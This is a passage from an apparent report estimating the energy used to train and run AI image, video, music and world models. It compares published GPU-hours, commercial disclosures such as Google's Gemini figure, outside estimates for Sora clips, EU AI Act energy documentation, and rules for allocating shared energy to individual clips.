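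The same table lists Google's Genie 3 as unable to run in real time on one GPU. But outsiders can't run Genie 3 on their own hardware, so this entry can't come from an ordinary test. Google opened the model to its US AI Ultra subscribers on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Gizmodo reported a price of $250 a month and a limit of one minute of play at a time. Both are consistent with heavy use of computing power, but they don't show how many chips serve each player, so any figure in watt-hours would be a guess.

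### One hour of play

A PlayStation 5 draws roughly 200 watts in a demanding game, or 200 Wh in an hour. For world models, the published hardware and Nvidia's power ratings give the following upper limits:

| System | Hardware | Players sharing it | GPU energy per player-hour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | RTX 5070 Ti | 1 | 300 Wh |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | RTX 5090 | 1 | 575 Wh |
| MIRA, four people playing | B200 (about 1,000 W) | 4 | 250 Wh |
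| MIRA, one person playing | B200 | 1 | 1,000 Wh |
| StreamRender-H3 | 8 GB200 (about 1,200 W each) | 1 (assumed) | 9,600 Wh |

The last row uses the hardware that Zhang and colleagues list for a rival system, which generates larger frames. None of these values is a power measurement, and a chip that is idle part of the time would use less.

The console figure covers the whole machine, while the others cover only the GPU, so the rest of the equipment has to be added to them. If the rest of a gaming PC drew 150 watts, Matrix-Game 4.0 on an RTX 5090 would use up to 725 Wh in an hour, 3.6 times as much as the console. For MIRA with four players, adding 15% for the server's processor and memory and then 10% for the building gives 316 Wh, while doubling the GPU figure gives 500 Wh. These estimates are 1.6 and 2.5 times the console's energy, and they exclude the device each player uses to receive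 the video.

The result for MIRA depends heavily on the number of human players. The model generates all four views together, so it does the same work for one person playing against three bots as for four people. That one person's share would be 1.3 to 2 kWh.

Using a PlayStation 5 as the comparison also favors the generated version, because the original Rocket League runs on the Nintendo Switch, which draws roughly 10 to 15 watts. Compared with the Switch, the generated version would use about 20 to 50 times as much energy per player, at a lower frame rate.

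### Why the hour is the better unit

Unlike a picture or song, a game has no natural unit of output. Energy use can be measured per frame, but this is misleading. A console drawing 200 watts uses 6.7 joules per frame at 30 frames per second and 3.3 joules at 60, but its electricity use per hour is the same. Frame generation could halve the energy per frame again without reducing the console's electricity use.

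Energy per hour of play includes the time a player spends reading a menu or standing still, when a reserved GPU may still be drawing power. It can also be compared directly with the energy use of a console or gaming PC, which anyone can check with a plug-in meter. Reports still need to give the resolution, frame rate and number of players, because an hour at 480p and 20 frames per second is not equivalent to an hour at 4K and 60.

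## Training: energy spent before the first output

The figures so far for images, clips, songs and hours of play don't include training the model. Training can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, so analysts usually give its energy in megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000 kWh).

### From GPU-hours to megawatt-hours

The standard estimate is a single multiplication:

training energy = number of GPUs × hours × average power × PUE

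Multiplying the first two terms gives the GPU-hours, which some developers publish. Kim and colleagues define the power term to include all the computing equipment, not only the GPUs.

*Seaweed-7B* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance, has one of the clearest disclosures of training compute for a video model. ByteDance trained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in 665,000 H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 GPUs running for 27.7 days. At the chip's rated 700 watts, the GPUs would have used 466 MWh.

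A chip's rated power is close to the most it will draw. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), H100s reached an average peak of 696 watts in a stress test. Chips in a training run average less because they spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another. Without a measurement to support the percentage, Coignion and colleagues assume 80% of rated power, which would lower the Seaweed-7B figure to 372 MWh.

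The energy used by the rest of the equipment is also uncertain. In the stress-test study's servers, four H100 GPUs should draw 2,800 watts at full load and the main processors another 720, which adds 26% to the GPU figure before counting fans and network equipment. With that addition and a PUE of 1.1, training Seaweed-7B would have taken about 640 MWh. Coignion and colleagues use larger multipliers: 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment, and a PUE of 1.49, the average in a European survey. Those would give 1,210 MWh for the same GPU-hours.

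### What developers have published

Some developers report the size of the cluster and the training time instead of GPU-hours. *Open-Sora* (2024), a report on an open video model, describes a cluster of 96 GPUs (12 × 8) running for about two weeks, which works out to roughly 32,300 GPU-hours. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024), a comparison of video models, gives 35,000 H100 GPU-hours for Open-Sora 1.2. The first figure is about 8% lower, which suggests that multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time gives a good estimate.

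*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) breaks down the training of a later version by stage. The training took 4,160 GPU-days on H200s, which have the same power rating as the H100. The developers did 63% of this work on 256-pixel videos, because training on a 129-frame clip at 768 pixels is 40 times slower.

*Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) reports about 1.1 million H200 GPU-hours for an entire research project on an image model called PSP-DiT, including failed runs.

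For Meta's 30-billion-parameter video model, *Movie Gen* (2024) lists up to 6,144 H100s and the number of steps and samples in each training stage. The number of steps doesn't show how long training took, so the energy has to be estimated from a FLOP count. A full-length clip at 768 pixels has about 73,700 positions. One pass through the network takes about 10.8 quadrillion FLOPs, 59% of them for comparing positions with one another. Training on the clip takes about three times as many, because the program also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

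The model processed 73.8 million clips at this resolution, after many more clips and images at 256 pixels. Training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in total. If the GPUs sustained 40% of their peak speed, this required 2.2 million GPU-hours and 1,560 MWh. The energy would be about 1,240 MWh at 50% of peak speed and 2,070 MWh at 30%.

The table applies the low and high equipment multipliers (1.38 and 2.6) to all five cases:

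| Model | Disclosed | Inferred GPU energy at rated power | Inferred data-centre energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 (video) | 96 GPUs for about two weeks | 23 MWh | 31–59 MWh |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video) | 4,160 H200 GPU-days | 70 MWh | 97–180 MWh |
| Seaweed-7B (video) | 665,000 H100 GPU-hours | 466 MWh | 640–1,210 MWh |
| PSP-DiT, whole project (image) | 1.1 million H200 GPU-hours | 770 MWh | 1,070–2,000 MWh |
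| Movie Gen (video) | GPU count, steps and samples | about 1,560 MWh | 2,200–4,000 MWh |

The Movie Gen row is the least certain. The Open-Sora team estimates that its model cost 5 to 10 times less to train than Movie Gen and a similar model, which implies 350 to 700 MWh of GPU energy for the larger models. But the FLOP count above would take 620 MWh even at the H100's theoretical peak speed, which no training run sustains. Some of Movie Gen's clips had only half the maximum number of frames, and if many did, the two estimates would be closer. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Coignion and colleagues estimate 1,800 MWh for a 30-billion-parameter model and 130 MWh for an efficient 14-billion-parameter model, about the size of the larger Wan2.1.

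Model size is a poor guide to these totals. The PSP-DiT project tested networks of only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, yet it used more GPU-hours than Seaweed-7B, partly because its figure covers every experiment, while most developers count only the final run.

### Failed runs and experiments

Before the final run, developers test designs and settings at smaller scale, and some of their larger runs fail. The experiments reported in the PSP-DiT paper took about 0.72 million of the project's 1.1 million GPU-hours, so the full project used 53% more than the reported experiments.

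To account for development, Coignion and colleagues add the energy of 0.5 to 6 extra runs to each final run, with 3 as the most likely value. For Seaweed-7B, 3 extra runs would raise the GPU energy from 466 to about 1,860 MWh. The range comes from studies of two other kinds of model. Developing OLMo, a language model, took about half as much energy as its final run, while developing Moshi, a speech model with a new design, took up to 40 times as much as its final run. No comparable record seems to exist for a commercial image or video generator, so development energy may be the largest unknown in any training total.

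### Models built on other models

Open-Sora 2.0's total is low partly because its developers started with Flux, an existing image model, and trained it to produce motion. The 4,160 GPU-days exclude Flux's own training. Similarly, *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report from Nvidia, describes building two of its three model sizes from versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images. Counting each model's training separately works for an industry-wide total, but it makes a model built this way appear to have taken less energy than one trained from scratch.

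### Preparing and captioning the data

Video models are trained on clips paired with written descriptions, and developers now use other AI models to write those descriptions. ByteDance used a 72-billion-parameter model to train a 7-billion-parameter one, then captioned its entire training set of about 100 million clips with the smaller model. Running the larger model on every clip would have taken far more computing. Meta used an 8-billion-parameter model for 70% of its captions and a 70-billion-parameter model for the rest.

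A rough calculation suggests that captioning accounts for a small part of the computing and energy used in a large project. If Meta's models processed 5,000 tokens of video and caption for each of 100 million clips, at the same 40% of peak speed, captioning would take about 19,000 GPU-hours and 13 MWh. That is less than 1% of the estimate for training Movie Gen. Four times as many tokens would raise the share to only about 3%.

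Labelling the training data takes up a much larger share of the computing in small projects. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe pictures in the training data affect image models, reports about 370 H100 GPU-hours for labelling 7.94 million images and 2,581 for 21 short training runs. In follow-up experiments on newer chips, labelling took about 1,500 GPU-hours and training took 1,000. Labelling energy depends on the size of the data set and of the labelling model, whereas training energy depends on the size of the data set, the size of the new model and the number of times the model is trained on the data.

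Sound adds further steps. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia ran one model on every candidate clip to separate speech from other sounds. Other models checked whether lips matched voices, detected music, transcribed speech and wrote the captions.

### Distillation and other later training

Developers often train a finished model further to make it faster. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) compares four such methods, which took between 364 and 2,774 GPU-hours on H20 chips. At the H20's rated 400 watts, that is 0.15 to 1.1 MWh. The lowest figure excludes a preparatory stage.

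*DSAQuant* (2026) describes training that adapts video models to lower-precision numbers. This training took about 64 GPU-days for Wan2.1 14B, or 0.6 MWh on the same chips.

Distilling a model takes very little energy compared with training the original, and the energy saved in use can quickly offset it. The distilled versions of Wan2.1 14B that Munir and colleagues tested used about 107 Wh less per clip than the original. If distillation took 1.1 MWh, the savings would offset it after about 10,000 clips.

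Generating the examples used for later training can take more energy than the training itself. DSAQuant adapted the smaller Wan2.1 model using synthetic videos, in 2,000 steps of 24 clips each. The adaptation took 8.19 GPU-days, or about 79 kWh. If all 48,000 clips were different and the same model generated them at 16.4 Wh each, making them took about 790 kWh, ten times as much. Reusing clips would reduce this, but a figure for the training time alone leaves out the energy used to generate them.

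### Borrowing from language models

In June 2026 the Carbon Trust reported that existing studies did not cover the training emissions of video models, so its estimates draw on language models. ByteDance had published the training GPU-hours for its video model Seaweed-7B the year before, but the emissions studies had not used them.

The best-known borrowed figure is 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers at Google and UC Berkeley published it in 2021, along with an estimate of 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The figure is now dated, because both the model and the chips are old. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.3, a more recent language model. That is about 20 times as much, even though it counts only the GPUs.

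Using one model's training emissions to estimate another's is particularly risky. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, is the same size as GPT-3. The Carbon Trust lists its training at 433 MWh, a third of GPT-3's energy, and 30 tonnes of emissions, about an eighteenth of GPT-3's. Most of the difference in emissions comes from the electricity grid. The energy figures aren't directly comparable either, because GPT-3's includes the rest of the server and the building, while BLOOM's covers only the GPUs.

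Video models also do different work per parameter than language models. Meta's engineers note that language models do most of their training on short sequences, while Movie Gen did most of its computation on sequences of about 73,000 tokens. A language model also compares each token only with earlier ones, which roughly halves the number of comparisons. A language model's training energy is therefore a poor estimate for a video model of the same size.

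Training energy can also be estimated from the energy of use, with a ratio taken from other AI systems. For two older language models, T5 and Switch, answering requests produced 1.5 to 2.5 times the emissions of training. Meta once gave a rough split of its AI power capacity as 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. For video, the Carbon Trust assumes that training adds between 0.1 and 1 times the emissions of inference, a range that includes these ratios. But the ratio depends on how popular a model becomes, so a model that few people use could be far outside that range.

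For open video models running on a studio's own computers, the Carbon Trust instead assumed training emissions of 50 to 500 tonnes, again based on language models. On the average US grid, the data-centre energy in the table, based on disclosed GPU-hours, gives about 40 to 75 tonnes for Open-Sora 2.0 and 260 to 500 for Seaweed-7B, so the assumed range fits both fairly well. It would be too low for Movie Gen, at roughly 900 to 1,700 tonnes.

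### One million clips or one billion

The training share of a single clip depends on how many clips the model makes in its lifetime. Take the lower data-centre estimate for Seaweed-7B, 644 MWh before rounding, and suppose each clip takes 100 Wh to generate, as the default Wan2.1 clip does with the data centre included. Dividing the training energy equally among the clips, which is only one of several possible rules, gives:

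| Clips in the model's lifetime | Training energy per clip | Training as a share of the clip's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 644 Wh | 87% |
| 360 million | 1.8 Wh | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.64 Wh | 0.6% |

Training and generation would account for equal amounts of energy at about 6.4 million clips. The middle row is one year's output at the rate Coignion and colleagues calculate for Kling, a large Chinese video service.

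The Carbon Trust's estimates for open models also depend mostly on the number of clips. Its lowest estimate, 0.12 g per clip, spreads 50 tonnes over 420 million clips a year, and its highest, 119 g per clip, spreads 500 tonnes over 4.2 million. The number of clips accounts for a factor of 100 in that thousandfold difference, and the training total accounts for a factor of 10.

Estimated training energy per clip is much higher for the whole industry than for a popular service, where it can appear close to zero. Coignion and colleagues attribute about a third of the sector's 724 GWh (724,000 MWh) in 2026 to training. Spread over 7.16 billion clips, that is about 34 Wh each, 19 times the figure in the middle row. They assume 20 to 40 training runs a year across at least 20 laboratories, so each run serves fewer clips than in the Kling example. They also use a higher average energy per run and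 the larger equipment multipliers. The biggest difference is their allowance for experiments and failed runs, which alone multiplies the training energy by about four.

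## Commercial services: what companies disclose and outsiders estimate

Most people who generate images, video or music use a commercial service, but the companies that run these services have published little about energy use except for text.

### Google's figure for a text prompt

The most detailed disclosure came from Google in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May of that year:

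| Component | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

To get these numbers, they recorded the power of the machines assigned to each model over a day or longer, added the building's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. They included the smaller models that sort and route prompts, but left out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device. If they had counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the result would have been 0.10 Wh per prompt.

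To get its published median, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. If one model answered 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and another answered the rest at 2 Wh, the median would be 0.2 Wh, but the average over all prompts would be 0.92 Wh. Multiplying Google's figure by its number of prompts could therefore badly underestimate the total. The median can also drop suddenly when a company moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model, which may explain part of the 33-fold fall that Google reports over one year.

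The emissions figure of 0.03 g per prompt depends on Google's purchases of clean electricity, which lower its carbon intensity from 345 to 94 g per kWh. Without them, the figure would be about 0.09 g.

Google's figure for Gemini text prompts does not cover generated images or video, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that it excludes Google's other AI products, and asks whether it covers the data centres that other companies operate for Google. Google does not appear to have published a figure for an image or clip since. The company's electricity demand grew 37% in a year, according to its 2026 environmental report as cited in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), but that figure covers the whole company.

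Google could use the same method for its video model, Veo, by dividing the energy used by the machines assigned to Veo by the number of clips generated. But a single average would be less useful than it is for text, because resolution and length can change a clip's energy use severalfold.

The Gemini study includes a measured allowance for idle machines, which tests of open video models lack. If idle machines took a tenth of a video service's total energy, as they did for Gemini, the 99.6 Wh calculated earlier for the smaller Wan2.1 model's default clip would rise to about 111 Wh. The allowance could be larger for a service with uneven demand. Google's full multiplier, 1.72 times the accelerator energy, probably suits video less well, because processors and memory add 43% to the accelerators' energy for Gemini prompts but only 15% for the Wan2.1 clip, which keeps its GPU much busier.

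### What other companies have published

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 Wh. He didn't say how the figure was calculated or whether it includes idle machines and cooling, so Elsworth and colleagues consider it impossible to compare with others. It also doesn't show how much energy OpenAI's image or video models use.

In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of one of its language models, estimating emissions of 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer. This figure is also for text. Disclosure is unusual even for language models. The Carbon Trust cites an analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, in which 84% of use in May 2025 went to models with no environmental disclosure. Only 2% went to models whose developers had published environmental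 data directly.

The Carbon Trust sent requests to the leading video developers but received no substantive reply. It suggests that some companies may not publish figures because they rent their computing and don't have energy readings from the data centre. Companies may also fear unfair comparisons with competitors that count less, or headlines that take a number out of context. A lack of readings from rented data centres can't explain why Google hasn't published a figure for video, since it has already taken such readings for text in its own data centres.

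### Estimating a closed service from outside

Outsiders can estimate the energy use of a closed service by guessing the size of its model and calculating how much computation it needs. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) does this for text, assuming a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two FLOPs per parameter for each token, the answer takes 100 trillion FLOPs, or about 0.1 seconds at an H100's peak speed. Epoch AI assumed that the chip sustains only 10% of that speed, so the answer takes about one second. It allowed 1,500 watts per GPU, including the server and building, and assumed average power was 70% of that, which gives about 0.3 Wh per answer.

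Epoch AI published its estimate four months before Altman gave 0.34 Wh. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI also found that other reasonable assumptions gave results from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Someone estimating the energy use of a video service would also have to guess the number of denoising steps and the amount of compression.

Epoch AI used prices to check its assumption about chip speed. A fully used H100 rented at $2 an hour could produce a million tokens from the open model Llama 3.1 405B for about 22 cents, but hosting companies charged an average of $3.50. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak speed.

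The same reasoning can be used to estimate a clip's energy use from its price. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and draws 1,300 watts, each dollar of computing corresponds to 650 Wh, so a clip sold for 50 cents would use at most 325 Wh. That limit holds only if the company pays about $2 an hour and covers its costs, since a subsidised clip could use much more. If the company has a large profit margin, the clip could use much less than the limit.

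Anyone with an account can also time a request, but the wait is not the same as GPU time. If a clip arrives after 60 seconds, one GPU running at 700 watts for that time would have used 12 Wh, and eight would have used 93 Wh. If the request spent half the minute in a queue, both figures would be twice too high. Timing is also less accurate for text because of batching, where the GPU processes many other users' requests during the same wait.

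The remaining approach is to measure a similar open model and assume that the commercial one behaves similarly. This avoids guessing the power draw, but the result depends on how the researchers ran the open model. Elsworth and colleagues found that two benchmarks of the same language model gave roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. For video, distilled versions of the larger Wan2.1 model used about 98% less energy than the original. Outsiders rarely know whether a commercial service uses a distilled model.

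### One kilowatt-hour for a Sora clip

*Every Sora AI video burns 1 Kilowatt hour*, a newsletter article from Reclaimed Systems, estimates that generating a ten-second clip with OpenAI's Sora 2 uses 936 Wh. The estimate is based on analysts' figures in *Forbes* for the cost of running the service. The analysts estimated that a clip occupied one GPU for 40 minutes and cost about $1.30, or $1.95 per GPU-hour. The article assumes that the GPU is an H100 and that it accounts for 1,300 watts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

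The article's figure of 936 Wh per clip is 8% higher than its own assumptions imply. Forty minutes at 1,300 watts uses 867 Wh. The article's total for the service gives the same result when 408 megawatts running for a day is divided among 11.3 million clips.

The power allowance is reasonable. Using Epoch AI's ceiling of 1,500 watts instead would raise the result to 1,000 Wh. The Wan2.1 clip used 99.6 Wh in 410 seconds, an average of 875 watts including the building's overhead, and using that average would lower the result to 583 Wh.

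The 40-minute figure matters far more. A practitioner commenting on Masley's blog cites a March 2024 estimate by Factorial Funds, an investment firm, that an H100 could generate five minutes of Sora video per hour. At that rate, a ten-second clip would take two minutes and 43 Wh. The estimate was for the first version of Sora, and Sora 2 may have needed more computation. Open models fall on both sides of the 40-minute figure. Two default 720p clips from the larger Wan2.1 model, enough for ten seconds, would take an H100 about an hour with standard software, while two from the smaller model would take 14 minutes. Forty minutes is possible for a large model, but a company serving millions of clips has a strong incentive to make it faster.

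According to Kotaku, *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Sora was losing about a million dollars a day and that its daily users peaked at a million before falling below 500,000. The analysts had assumed 4.5 million users, a quarter of them making ten clips a day, at a total cost of nearly $15 million a day.

At $1.95 an hour and 1,300 watts, a million dollars would buy 667 MWh a day, an average of 28 megawatts. That is about a fifteenth of the 408 megawatts in the newsletter. The energy per clip depends on how many clips shared it:

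| Assumption | GPU time per clip | Power | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter's inputs | 40 min | 1,300 W | 867 Wh |
| Epoch AI's power ceiling | 40 min | 1,500 W | 1,000 Wh |
| Power as for the Wan2.1 clip | 40 min | 875 W | 583 Wh |
| Factorial Funds' speed | 2 min | 1,300 W | 43 Wh |
| $1 million a day, 1.25 million clips | 25 min | 1,300 W | 533 Wh |
| $1 million a day, 2.5 million clips | 12 min | 1,300 W | 267 Wh |
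| $1 million a day, 11.3 million clips | 2.7 min | 1,300 W | 59 Wh |

The rows with 1.25 and 2.5 million clips use 500,000 and one million users, but keep the analysts' assumption about how many clips each user made. The reported loss therefore casts much more doubt on the newsletter's total than on its figure per clip. Even with fewer users, a clip could have used more than half a kilowatt-hour.

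The loss on Sora is also an imperfect measure of what OpenAI spent on computing. If Sora earned any revenue, OpenAI spent more than a million dollars a day on it, but staff and other costs would leave less of that for computing. OpenAI may also pay less than $1.95 per GPU-hour, in which case the same money would buy more computing time and use more energy. One kilowatt-hour is near the top of the plausible range, and the evidence doesn't favor any particular lower value.

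Such estimates can seem more certain as they are repeated. Know Your Compute's *Video Generation* gives Sora 500 Wh per clip, which it describes as a mid-range value between a *Wall Street Journal* figure of 20–100 Wh and an upper bound of 1,000 Wh. Choosing a value between two uncertain estimates adds no evidence. The site also gives 400 Wh for Google's Veo 3, based on hardware specifications and tests of Google's developer interface, but acknowledges that Google has published no official figure.

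Outsiders can no longer run new tests on Sora. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, and developers' access closes on 24 September, according to 80 Level. OpenAI moved Sora's computing power to coding, business and agent products, according to The Decoder. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a plan to bring Sora back, but a new version could use a different amount of energy.

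### Why the total is unknown

To calculate the electricity used by all generated media, researchers would need to know how many outputs people make, at what settings, and how much energy each one uses. The available figures usually cover only one of these three. The total would also have to include the energy used for training and by idle machines.

Suno's volume is fairly clear, at 7 million songs a day, but estimates of its energy use span an almost 200-fold range. The service would use about 1 GWh a year if each song took 0.4 Wh, the low estimate given earlier for an open music model, and 192 GWh if each took 75 Wh, a figure that circulates online.

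A count of clips also leaves out their resolution and other settings. The larger Wan2.1 model, for example, used about four and a half times as much energy per clip at 720p as at 480p.

It is hard to estimate the energy used to generate media from a company's total electricity use, because the same data centres also run search, email and chatbots. The Carbon Trust cites a projection that all AI will use 200–400 TWh a year by 2030 (1 TWh is a billion kWh), but the projection doesn't separate media from text.

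Coignion and colleagues put AI video's electricity use in 2026 at 724 GWh, equal to about 0.17% of the 415 TWh that all data centres used in 2024. Their estimate is the most complete described so far. It includes training and works out at about 100 Wh per clip. The newsletter's figure of 408 megawatts for Sora alone would come to about 3,570 GWh a year, about five times their estimate for the whole sector.

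Even if the sector used five times the estimate, its share would still be below 1% of the 2024 total. This gives a useful sense of scale, but the estimate leaves out images, music and games, and most of its energy figure per clip comes from modelling.

### Energy records under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document some of the missing information. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*,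 a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The public can't see these records because Article 53 makes them confidential. The only item providers must publish is a summary of the content used for training. The Carbon Trust expects the Act to lead eventually to disclosure of training energy, but the current text requires disclosure to authorities, not to users or researchers.

The Act also exempts many open models from this documentation, unless they are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". Researchers can't run closed models and measure them themselves, and the energy figures for these models exist only in confidential files. Companies must document the energy consumption of a model, not of an image or clip. The requirement applies only to general-purpose models, which may not include every specialised image, video or music generator.

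The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

How strictly the energy rule applies is still in dispute. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse them from documenting energy use in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry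 on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

Article 53 also lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating energy use, so that providers' figures are comparable. In April and May 2026, the Commission consulted developers for a study that could lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). A public label could give users energy information that the confidential documentation doesn't, especially if it covered individual images and clips at stated settings.

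## Dividing shared energy among individual outputs

A label for individual clips would need a rule for dividing shared energy as well as a measurement, because a clip shares most of its equipment. It may share a processor with other requests. It also shares a data centre with idle machines and cooling equipment, and a model with every other clip that model makes. Dividing the shared energy, or the resulting emissions, among individual outputs is called allocation. Two analysts with the same meter readings can publish very different figures for a clip if they allocate the total differently.

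Carbon accountants look for a rule for dividing shared emissions that reflects cause and effect. The Carbon Trust gives the example of a fabric mill, which can divide its emissions by mass because heavier output needs more raw material and energy. AI has no single quantity that works as well as mass does for fabric, so each shared item needs its own rule.

### Splitting a batch

When a GPU processes several requests together, its sensor records one energy total for the whole batch. Dividing that total equally among the outputs, as Chung and colleagues do for images and video, is fair if the outputs have the same size and number of steps.

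Chatbot answers vary in length, so an equal split would assign as much energy to a one-line reply as to an essay. For text, the team instead waits until the batch is full and divides the energy by the number of tokens produced. This still slightly understates the energy used by long answers. With 128 requests in a batch, Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 in long reasoning tasks, because the model has to read more stored text for each new token.

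For video, the choice of rule for dividing energy matters little because batching barely changes the energy per clip. The larger disagreements are about how to account for the energy used by equipment that isn't generating anything.

### Idle machines and cooling

Two 720p clips from the smaller Wan2.1 model show how much the rule for idle machines can matter. The short clip has the default 81 frames, and the long clip has 192 (eight seconds at 24 frames per second). Using the formula from Delavande and colleagues, the Carbon Trust estimates that the long clip takes 381 Wh on the GPU, or 494 Wh including the rest of the data centre. The same method gives 79 and 102 Wh for the short clip.

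Suppose a service makes 1,000 short clips and 1,000 long ones, and idle machines account for a tenth of its electricity, as they did for Google's text prompts. The idle machines then use about 66 kWh. Dividing that energy equally adds 33 Wh to every clip, which raises the short clip to 135 Wh and the long one to 527 Wh. Dividing it in proportion to the energy used to generate each clip brings the short clip to 113 Wh and the long one to 549 Wh.

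The proportional rule is more reasonable here, because a service that makes longer clips needs more spare machines. But it doesn't account for the time of day. Operators keep spare capacity mainly for busy periods, so one could argue that clips made at the peak should be assigned most of the idle energy. Dividing it that way would require hourly records, which outsiders don't have.

Cloud companies face the same problem with customers who reserve machines and leave them unused. According to the Carbon Trust, Amazon Web Services divides emissions among racks by planned power draw, then among its services by usage, then among customers. Amazon's method counts hardware assigned to a service even when it is not fully used. A studio that reserved a GPU all day to make ten clips could therefore get a much higher figure per clip than one that paid only for the minutes it used.

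Cooling and power losses are simpler to divide, because applying the building's PUE gives every kilowatt-hour of computing the same overhead. This is a fair approximation over a year, though an extra hour of computing probably adds more cooling energy in summer than in winter.

### Manufacturing

The emissions from making a GPU don't depend on how much energy it later uses, so time is a better basis than energy for dividing them. Each output's share depends on the GPU's working life, which the Carbon Trust puts at two to five years. The 1.5 g calculated earlier for the default clip is based on a four-year life. A two-year life would double this to 3.0 g, and a five-year life would reduce it to 1.2 g.

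A job may also use only part of a server. To account for this, the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that writes standards for measuring software emissions, combines the job's share of time with its share of the server's resources. A clip that used two of a server's eight GPUs would get a quarter of the server's manufacturing emissions for that period.

Data centre buildings usually add little to the emissions from the computers' electricity use. The Carbon Trust assumes 7,000 kg of CO2 equivalent per square metre for a building and its cooling and electrical equipment, or 117 kg a year over 60 years. In a typical Virginia data centre, electricity for the computers on each square metre causes about 22,900 kg a year, so the building adds 0.5%. In a French data centre with less equipment per square metre and cleaner electricity, the computers' electricity causes about 1,500 kg a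 year, so the building adds 8%. The Carbon Trust would let analysts leave the building out if they can show that it adds less than 1%.

### Three rules for training

Training energy is the hardest to divide because it was used before any of the clips existed. An analyst can give every output an equal share, divide the training energy in proportion to the energy each output takes to generate, or leave training out of the user's figure.

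Take the 644 MWh estimated earlier for training Seaweed-7B, and suppose the model makes 5 million short clips and 5 million long ones, with the same energy per clip as the two Wan2.1 examples:

| Rule | Training share, short clip | Total, short clip | Training share, long clip | Total, long clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per clip | 64 Wh | 166 Wh | 64 Wh | 558 Wh |
| In proportion to generation energy | 22 Wh | 124 Wh | 107 Wh | 601 Wh |
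| None for the user | 0 | 102 Wh | 0 | 494 Wh |

Giving each clip an equal share of the training energy is easy to explain, but it makes short clips look worse and long ones better. With a less popular model, it can even reverse a comparison. Two short clips together take 204 Wh to generate, and one long clip takes 494 Wh. If the model made fewer than about 2.2 million clips in its lifetime, each clip's share of the training energy would exceed 290 Wh, and the two short clips would have the higher total.

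The Carbon Trust prefers the proportional rule for this reason. Training is then the same percentage of every clip's footprint, and users always get a lower figure for choosing a lower resolution or a shorter clip. But the rule exaggerates what they save. Switching from the long clip to the short one lowers the total by 477 Wh in the table, but 85 Wh of that is training energy already used, so the real saving is 392 Wh.

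Both rules also depend on a forecast of how many outputs the model will produce. If a provider expects 10 million clips and the model makes 20 million, the fixed shares will add up to twice the training energy. If it makes only 5 million, half of the training energy will not be assigned to any clip. A provider could correct the shares each year, but this would change the footprint of a film studio that had already published its figure.

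Leaving out training energy avoids having to forecast how many outputs a model will produce, and gives users a number they can influence. But if every user leaves it out, it appears in nobody's footprint unless the developer reports it separately.

### What the standards count

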